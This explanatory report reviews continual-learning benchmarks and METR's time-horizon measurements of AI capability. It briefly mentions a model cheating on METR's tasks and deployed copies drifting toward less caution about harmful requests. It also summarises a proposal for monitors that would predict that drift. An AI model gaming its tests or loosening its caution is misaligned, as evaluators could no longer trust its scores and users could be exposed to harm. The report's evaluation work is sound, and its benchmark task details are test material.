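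With retrieval, the harness stores many memories and gives the model only the few that seem most relevant to the current task. The store can be far bigger than the model's input, but the fact about tax helps only if the search finds it.

Finally, the developer can train the model on the week's events, which changes its weights. The fact then takes up no room in the input, but the training may also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

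People call all of these continual learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts them by where the experience persists: in the context, in an external store (notes or retrieval), or in the system's own parameters. It leaves out new model versions because a developer decides to retrain the model, so the system isn't adapting by itself. A model that knows this year's news because its training data is newer has not learned from experience in this sense.

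### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Training it on a new task may change weights that an earlier task depended on, and performance on the earlier task can collapse. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

The traditional test trains a model on several tasks in turn and measures its accuracy on all of them after each stage. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after stage i, with stage 0 the untrained model, and let K be the number of tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses two standard summaries:

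backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over tasks 2 to K

Suppose a model scores 70% on task A right after training on A, and 60% on task B right after training on B. After training on task C, it scores 50% on A and 58% on B. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, −20 and −2, or −11 points, so the model has forgotten a good deal. Forward transfer is positive if training on A made the model better at B before it trained on B.

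A developer who reports only what a model has newly learned can hide its loss of older knowledge. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained models on newer text and found that, across different models, training speeds and datasets, the versions that learned more new facts also forgot more old ones, though some gained more than they lost.

A system can forget even when its weights are frozen. One method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* leaves the model's weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrites its instructions. Its score on financial questions improved by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method rewrote the instructions for biology.

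### Whether AI needs to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an influential essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of continual learning limits AI's value. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. The human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and got better, while the models did not improve.

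Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone only in writing. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong for the next one to read. This repeats with each new student, but none of them learns to play, however good the instructions become.

Models improve within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions were often good, but this improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summarizing the session only partly helps. Patel reports that Claude Code would undo an improvement to a program because its summary had left out the reason for the change. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. In a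 December 2025 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release partial versions of this ability soon but thought matching people might take another 5 to 10 years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that broad training before release and in-context learning may together be enough for most of what people want from AI. A new programmer might need six months to learn a company's code, while a model loads it into its context and starts work. A context of a million tokens (word fragments) can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read, and Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a scientific one. He also thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

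Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code already records most of what a newcomer has to learn. Few other jobs leave such a complete record. Patel also noted that context lengths had grown little in about two years and that users found models less reliable with very long contexts.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned a different step in a comment under the 2025 essay. Greenblatt argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. AI was worse at judging its own work and needed more examples to learn from, Greenblatt thought, but both differences were of degree and shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that in mid-2025 the main obstacle for AI on most useful tasks was something other than learning.

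The answer depends on how much of a job fits into text. If a worker's useful experience came to 30,000 tokens a day, a million tokens would hold about 33 days of it, and six months of working days would need nearly four million. Better engineering could make contexts that long. But if the experience is mostly taste or timing that nobody can put into words, a longer context won't capture it. A test can check both sides' predictions by comparing a system that has a full record of its past work with one that has notes, and measuring how much each gains.

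### Why a row of ordinary questions is not enough

Having a model answer an existing benchmark's questions in order, without a restart, doesn't test whether it learns from experience. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa says people suggest this approach more than any other. But solving a geometry problem reveals almost nothing about the unrelated number theory problem that comes next, so even a perfect learner would have almost nothing to learn.

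A score that rises during the test wouldn't prove much about whether the model learns from experience, because the later questions might be easier or the model might only have got used to the answer format. A strong model can also do well on every question without learning anything during the test, because developers have already trained it on a great deal of mathematics.

Tests of recall show whether a system kept a fact, but not whether experience made it better at any kind of work. For example, a tester can mention a birthday in one conversation and ask for the date fifty conversations later.

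### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a task. First, a system must start well below the best possible score, and general training must not be enough to close the gap. Second, the problems in the task must share something the system can discover and reuse. Third, the system must get information it can learn from, such as an error message or the result of a hand of poker. Two or three specialists in the field then checked that each task was realistic and that experience should help.

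Six tasks met the conditions, with 301 problems in all.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 19 | Where things are in the code | A second project replaces the first |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | More transmitters become active |
| Database questions | 40 | How the tables work | The database is reorganised |
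| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | Opponents change and return |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | How demand grows by product and city | A different store's data each year |
| Patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival | Five studies name and code traits differently |

In the database task, for example, an agent has to answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews whose layout it doesn't know. The designers shortened the column names, so the price is "prc" and a verified purchase is "vrf". Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One misleading column has out-of-date ratings, and only for some of the products.

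The agent may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose question 8 is about the number of verified purchases of electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. One that has to find them again might need three and score 0.80.

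After question 20, the designers reorganise the database. They add a new price column for electronics but leave the old one in place with outdated prices. They also split the dates for instrument reviews into year and month, and replace one table but keep the old version under a different name. An agent that trusts its memory completely will get wrong answers from columns that still look fine. A good learner has to notice the changes and discard only what no longer holds.

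### Gain and normalised gain

A high score on these tasks could still come from a strong model that learns nothing. Asawa and colleagues therefore compare a stateful run, in which the system keeps its experience from one problem to the next, with a stateless run, in which they reset it before every problem. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score on the same problems. A hard problem lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

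Tasks have different scales, and a system that already scores high without experience has less room to improve. To combine tasks, the benchmark divides the gain by the room that was left:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose the maximum score is 1 and experience raises one model's score from 0.40 to 0.55. Its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A stronger model's score rises from 0.70 to 0.73, a normalised gain of 0.03/0.30, or 0.10. The first model learned more from its experience, although the second is still better at the task.

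In the database task, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 per question with its experience and 0.21 without it, a normalised gain of 44%. Without experience, the agent often scored zero on a question. Most of the gain came from fewer zero scores rather than from small savings in queries.

Readers need the score as well as the normalised gain, which can mislead when there is little room left to improve. A rise from 0.96 to 0.98 would give a gain of 0.50, twice the first model's figure, for an improvement that few users would notice. A high gain can also come from a very low starting score. On the survival task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the 12 systems but the lowest score, because it did even worse without the notepad.

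### What the first results showed

The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, captured 25.4% of the available room. With plain context, the harness leaves the whole history in the input. The table compares ways of keeping experience for two models. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, Mem0 retrieves the ten most relevant memories, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise the history when it grows long.

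| Model | Way of keeping experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. It did beat the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched it at the same price. The top two results are also too close to separate, with error ranges of 3.6 and 5.7 points. The true ranges are probably wider, because the testers ran each stateless system only once and the published ranges leave out the chance variation in that run. They ran each stateful system five times, except Codex, which they ran once.

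Experience sometimes made performance worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about a third as much with a notepad as it did with no memory. Asawa and colleagues saw many systems form a mistaken belief early and keep it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the fifteenth survival study, an agent encountered patient groups whose traits were missing from the new data. It had evidence about those traits from earlier studies, but it decided that the groups belonged to some other study and submitted the same estimate for all 28.

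Other systems gave up their beliefs too quickly. One agent concluded from a sales result that it had forecast too many bed frames, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When it then decided that this was too low, it forgot that it had just corrected the opposite mistake and jumped to a forecast that rose from 321 to 580 over five years.

The figure of 25.4% understates how close the systems came to the best score any learner could achieve. To reach the maximum, a system would have to report all 13 channels from the first scan in the radio task, when most are still silent, and answer every question in the database task without a single exploratory query. A human score would be a fairer comparison, but Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, says only that work on one is under way for some of the tasks.

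On 25 November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 families. Its averages differ from the paper's. Plain context and Claude Code tie for the highest gain at 24.1%. For GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead of plain context, and the notepad's gain is twice what the paper reports. The middle of the ranking clearly depends on how the organisers combine the task scores. Given how fast ARC-AGI-3 scores rose during 2026, results for models from the spring are a poor guide to what current models can learn.

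### Memorising a task or getting better at new ones

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), a test from November, does include newer models and also compares keeping notes with changing weights. It presents a stream of 200 puzzles built from 25 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Each task appears eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the system can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. Each example it requests and each wrong answer adds one unit to its penalty, and failing the puzzle brings the maximum penalty of 16.

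After the stream, the testers freeze the system and give it 100 new puzzles from tasks it has seen and 100 from tasks it hasn't. On each set, they measure how much less of its budget the system uses than a copy that kept nothing from the stream. If the copy uses 40% of its budget and the system uses 30%, the system has used a quarter less. A reduction on the seen tasks shows memorisation, while a reduction on the unseen tasks shows that the system has become a better solver.

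| System | Saved on known tasks | Saved on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent harness as shipped | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, examples stored automatically | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, programs stored automatically | 65% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, agent harness with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained | 57% | 29% |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column is clearly above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed the same pattern in three harnesses. With the harnesses as shipped, it made no measurable savings. When the testers told it to write a program for each task, check it and reuse it, it saved 62% to 72% on known tasks but made no measurable savings on unseen ones.

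The poor results often had mundane causes. One harness kept the rule GLM had written down for every task, but it showed the model only six stored entries, which it selected before receiving the next task. The rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 occasions. An evaluator who saw only the score might have concluded that the model couldn't learn.

In the weight training, Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model that had expert guidance. But Qwen got little from GLM's notes. Even when both models had guidance, the notes saved Qwen 34% on known tasks and nothing measurable on unseen ones. Some of the benefit of training came from learning to use the harness. The untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

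This is good evidence that small models can learn something from weight changes that they don't learn from notes. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, which may need less guidance on what to store. The study mostly used small models on the easiest ARC puzzles, and some of one harness's learning tools failed to load. The first author's employer builds agent systems, but it didn't build any of the three in the study.

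### New facts and changed facts

Much of what a deployed system has to learn is factual, but it must do more than store facts. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system has absorbed new information from the news, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users. The designers can generate new questions as events happen, which helps reduce contamination.

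ImprintBench covers six abilities. Suppose a system reads that a town's library has moved to Mill Street.

- It should be able to repeat the new address (acquisition).
- It should stop giving the old one (temporal update).
- It should understand "the building the council sold" as the old library (referential resolution).
- It should combine the move with a map it already knows to work out the nearest bus stop (composition).
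- It should bring up the move when a user plans to return a book, without being asked about the address (implicit relevance).
- It should admit that it doesn't know the new opening hours (boundary awareness).

A plain recall test covers only the first of these. ImprintBench found systematic failures both in systems that retrieve information and in systems that train on it, so neither approach fully answers Patel's complaint.

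*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and explains why no method is best in every setting. It distinguishes learning a new domain from keeping up with facts that change. In a new domain, the model should add a skill and keep its old ones. When a fact changes, the model should replace the old belief and leave everything else alone. A method that protects old knowledge well can therefore be bad at correcting it.

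Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while holding it close to its own earlier answers, shows the conflict. At the end of a series of three unrelated tasks, it was the only method that scored at or above its starting level on all three. But it did badly on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better on the changed facts, but it ended up only 1.6 points above the untrained model on average. It did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback is mostly noise.

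These results come from a single small model, so they don't establish which methods would work best on larger ones. But they show that the claim "our system learns continually" is too vague to test until the developer says what kind of change the system can handle.

### Judging the whole path

All these tests score a system at one point in time. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a system that keeps changing after release. Two copies of the same model can become quite different after a year with different users, and the developer's pre-release tests describe neither copy. The copies may gain an ability nobody tested for, or become less cautious about harmful requests.

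Such changes can affect behavior that nobody meant to change. When a developer rewarded one model for a "nerdy" personality, the model also began to mention goblins more often. This happened during ordinary training, so the developer could look for side effects before release. If a system learned separately from each customer, nobody could check for the side effects of that learning before the customer encountered them.

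Retesting every copy after every change would cost far too much, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two substitutes. Before release, testers would run many copies through long series of sessions with simulated users, some of them hostile. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and how it tends to behave. They would then train a monitor on these records to predict how a copy in real use will change, so the developer can step in before it does.

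Prediction may be impossible. Tiny differences in early experience could grow, as they do in weather, until two copies of a system have nothing in common. A system could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, of which the simulations reach only the harmless ones. A single bad run is enough to prove that a problem exists, but it can't be ruled out by any number of good runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers could make prediction easier by limiting how much experience a system accumulates, or by rolling the system back when the monitor can no longer track it.

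The proposal has no results yet, so nobody knows how well such a monitor would work. But measuring more than once is useful even without the monitor. If a system's score rises from 50% to 80% over its first 20 tasks and falls back to 60% by the hundredth, a single test at task 20 would show only the improvement.

### Choices for an evaluator

The order of the problems affects what a system can learn. A system that sees a misleading example first and keeps relying on it may do worse than it would with another order. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the problems within each stage and average over five runs, while Lenton and colleagues give every system the same order. A fixed order makes the comparison between systems cleaner, but a lead might depend on that order, so evaluators should test several orders if they can.

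An evaluator also has to decide how much the world should change during the test. Some change is needed, because without it a system that memorises everything and never questions it looks ideal, but if everything changes all the time, memory is useless. Continual Learning Bench separates the gain on the first problem of each new stage, which it calls stability, from the gain on the rest, which it calls plasticity. This split is sensible, but the stability figure is based on very few problems. In poker it uses five hands out of 120, and the system has no experience yet at the first of these. Testing ten or twenty problems straight after each change would make the figure more reliable. The system also causes some changes itself, as when a coding agent's early shortcuts make its later work harder.

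To test retention, an evaluator has to repeat old tasks after a gap, changing the details so that a stored answer doesn't help. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists TemporalWiki, which checks whether a model keeps old facts while it learns new ones, and SEAGym, which also records how a system develops and the resources its updates use. A system may retain a lesson without acting on it. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested whether experience turns into automatic behaviour, and none of 17 models scored above 66%. They scored 75.0% on picking up preferences but only 17.6% on inhibition, or holding back from a response.

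Ways of learning from experience also differ in cost. With plain context, the model has to process its whole history again for every task. If each task adds 5,000 tokens, a system that keeps everything will have processed about 25 million tokens after 100 tasks, compared with half a million for one that starts fresh each time. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A higher price doesn't guarantee more learning. In Continual Learning Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with plain context achieved a gain of 16.4% for under $8 a run, almost twice ACE's gain for about an eighth of the price. Changing the weights moves much of the cost into training, and a company that trains a separate copy for each customer has to pay to train and check each one every time.

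## Measuring how long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours are more familiar than points on a capability index, and few people could say what a rise from 150 to 155 points lets a model do. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is one of the best known in AI, but people often misread it.

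### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. The method starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set METR used for the first part of 2026 has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

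METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

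Next, the AI attempts each task, usually six times. METR records whether each attempt succeeded and ignores how long it took.

The last step is to fit a curve. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR assumes that every doubling of human time reduces the odds of success by the same factor. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the human time for a task and b is the slope, the chance of success is

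P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

A computer finds the h and b that best match the AI's successes and failures. Each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that no single type of problem dominates the result.

### A model with a four-hour horizon

Suppose the fitted curve for a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is

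1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 77%

The chance of success on a 16-hour task, two doublings longer than 4 hours, is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of 4 hours, which gives about 48 minutes.

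That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for the models they tested. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable results, but it depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one on which success declines exponentially with human time. The two curves gave similar rankings of the models on a set of math problems, but with the exponential curve, a model with a 4-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes instead of 48.

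The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that, oddly, a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon as a result. Suppose a new version of the model solves more of the very long tasks and does no worse on the short ones. Its 50% horizon might rise to 5 hours while the slope flattens to 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 48 minutes to 27.

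The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is just over a minute for the original model, but this figure is unreliable. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The 50% figure is an average across tasks, not the chance that a model will succeed on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected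 if the attempts had been independent. A model that fails a task will therefore often fail it again.

### What the hours refer to

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an agent might finish an 8-hour task in one or two hours. An agent that runs unattended for 30 hours doesn't necessarily have a 30-hour horizon, since it may have spent most of that time on something a person could do in an afternoon.

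An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do everything an employee does in a working day. METR times people who are new to each project, and an employee who knows the code might need 30 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer 2 hours. The tasks also come with clear instructions and involve no coworkers or customers, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did much worse on messier tasks.

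An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, either. Even if people step in half as often, each problem they fix may be more complicated.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models interpreted images poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. A claim such as "AI has a horizon of a week" is therefore incomplete without the type of task.

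A horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work, because the method depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and another team's similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa had expected a correlation, because the price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs, and can't explain the result.

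A model's time horizon reflects its knowledge and coding skill as well as its planning, and the success rate alone can't separate them. METR tries to choose tasks that require sustained work. It counts a thousand separate 1-hour math problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that can be understood only in light of the earlier ones. But people also spend hours looking things up and revising drafts, while models look up less and often write the code in one go. A model that already knows the software library could finish an 8-hour task with hardly any planning.

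### From 50 minutes to a work week

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the horizon of the best models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes, and later figures rose quickly.

| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
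| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

METR changed the tasks twice over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, and that models were becoming too capable for those tasks to measure well.

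Even 31 long tasks were too few, because the fit needs a good number of tasks that the model fails in order to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people over 8 hours at least once, so the upper end of the estimate depended heavily on the other five. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The estimates of 71 and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR scored the model's cheating, are far above that limit.

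On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's time horizon update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which the models were weaker. Faisal (2026), citing a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

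A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while one every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. The faster pace had already appeared by January 2026, when Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, also put growth at about tenfold a year but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

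The work-week figure fits the faster trend. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 46 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. If it doubled every seven months, it would have been 24 hours. This is only modest support for the faster trend, because the February figure could be several times too high or too low. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

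Some horizons quoted for recent models are estimated from other scores, not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style hours. This conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Astra's 80% horizon would be about 8 hours if its work-week figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, and 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The converted figure would then be more than three times too high.

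### Errors in the human times

METR's standard calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one or two successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%.

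Systematic errors had a larger effect. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, but if someone gives up on a task after 6 hours, the task probably takes longer than those attempts suggest. Kwa defends this choice on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. On the other hand, the recorded times may be too long, since professionals who already know a project would be faster than METR's newcomers. An error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

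The doubling time is much steadier because an error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor cancels out. If all the human times should be 2.3 times longer, horizons of 4 and 8 hours become 9.2 and 18.4 hours, which is still one doubling.

Errors in the human times that grow with task length do affect the estimated doubling time, but only slightly if the tasks cover a wide enough range. These tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the human times are right for the shortest tasks and the error grows steadily to a factor of two for the longest, the range gains or loses one doubling, which changes the doubling time by 7% or 8%.

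ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the measured times for the long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Such errors can matter a great deal over a short period. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The same problem affects the later comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out 2.5 months apart. The horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12, which is a doubling every two months. If the experts' guesses for the longest tasks were 50% too long and the true horizon was 8 hours, the doubling time would be 3.7 months. Faisal reports that most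 human times in METR's November suite are also estimates, so the current figure of 3.6 months could have the same error.

### Whether each doubling is an equal step

The dispute over the units of a capability index also applies to measuring tasks in hours. METR assumes in its formula that going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute task adds as much difficulty for AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases.

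Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline could bend to fit the data, but difficulty could never fall as tasks got longer, and the curve had the same shape for every AI model.

Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, even much longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to the straight line METR assumes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look the same on METR's chart.

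To check that the spline wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been held out. Both of their versions did better than the strongest version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' estimated horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

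The correction therefore changes the chart's older points more than its recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, and after rescaling, these scores almost perfectly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart may be a good record of ability on its tasks even where the conversion to human hours is poor.

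This result matters more for tasks longer than those studied, which took people up to about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate. If tasks of 20 and 60 hours are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could triple the horizon. Difficulty might instead rise steeply, so that the horizon grows slowly even as models get much better. METR's November suite includes tasks in this longer range. Anyone publishing a horizon of a week or more should therefore also show how difficulty relates to human time among the long tasks.

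### Practice on similar tasks

METR's original tasks are verifiable, like those companies use for reinforcement learning. METR bars the companies that run open models for it from keeping its private tasks, but developers can train on similar tasks without them. Kwa accepts that this is a problem. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build automatically graded tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard for a small nonprofit. Task selection can also introduce bias, because METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two.

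Other evidence suggests that such training accounts for some of the acceleration. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly targeted. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, and suggests this may be because recent training hasn't focused on solving machine-learning problems without external tools, as WeirdML requires. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

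*WeirdML time horizons* applies METR's method to the WeirdML benchmark and finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, with a confidence interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Timing people was too expensive, so language models predicted how long a typical AI researcher would need, which makes the horizon lengths themselves doubtful. GPT-4's horizon is about 24 minutes and Opus 4.6's is about 38 hours, compared with about 4 minutes and 12 hours on METR's tasks. Still, the results show that rapid growth isn't limited to METR's tasks and appears even on a benchmark that recent training may not have targeted.

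In some cases, the horizon also seems too low. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), either of which would take a person working alone weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than a horizon of about 12 hours would suggest. These projects have unusually precise specifications, which again suggests that success depends on how clearly someone can define and check the result as well as on how long the work takes.

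### How much weight the trend can bear

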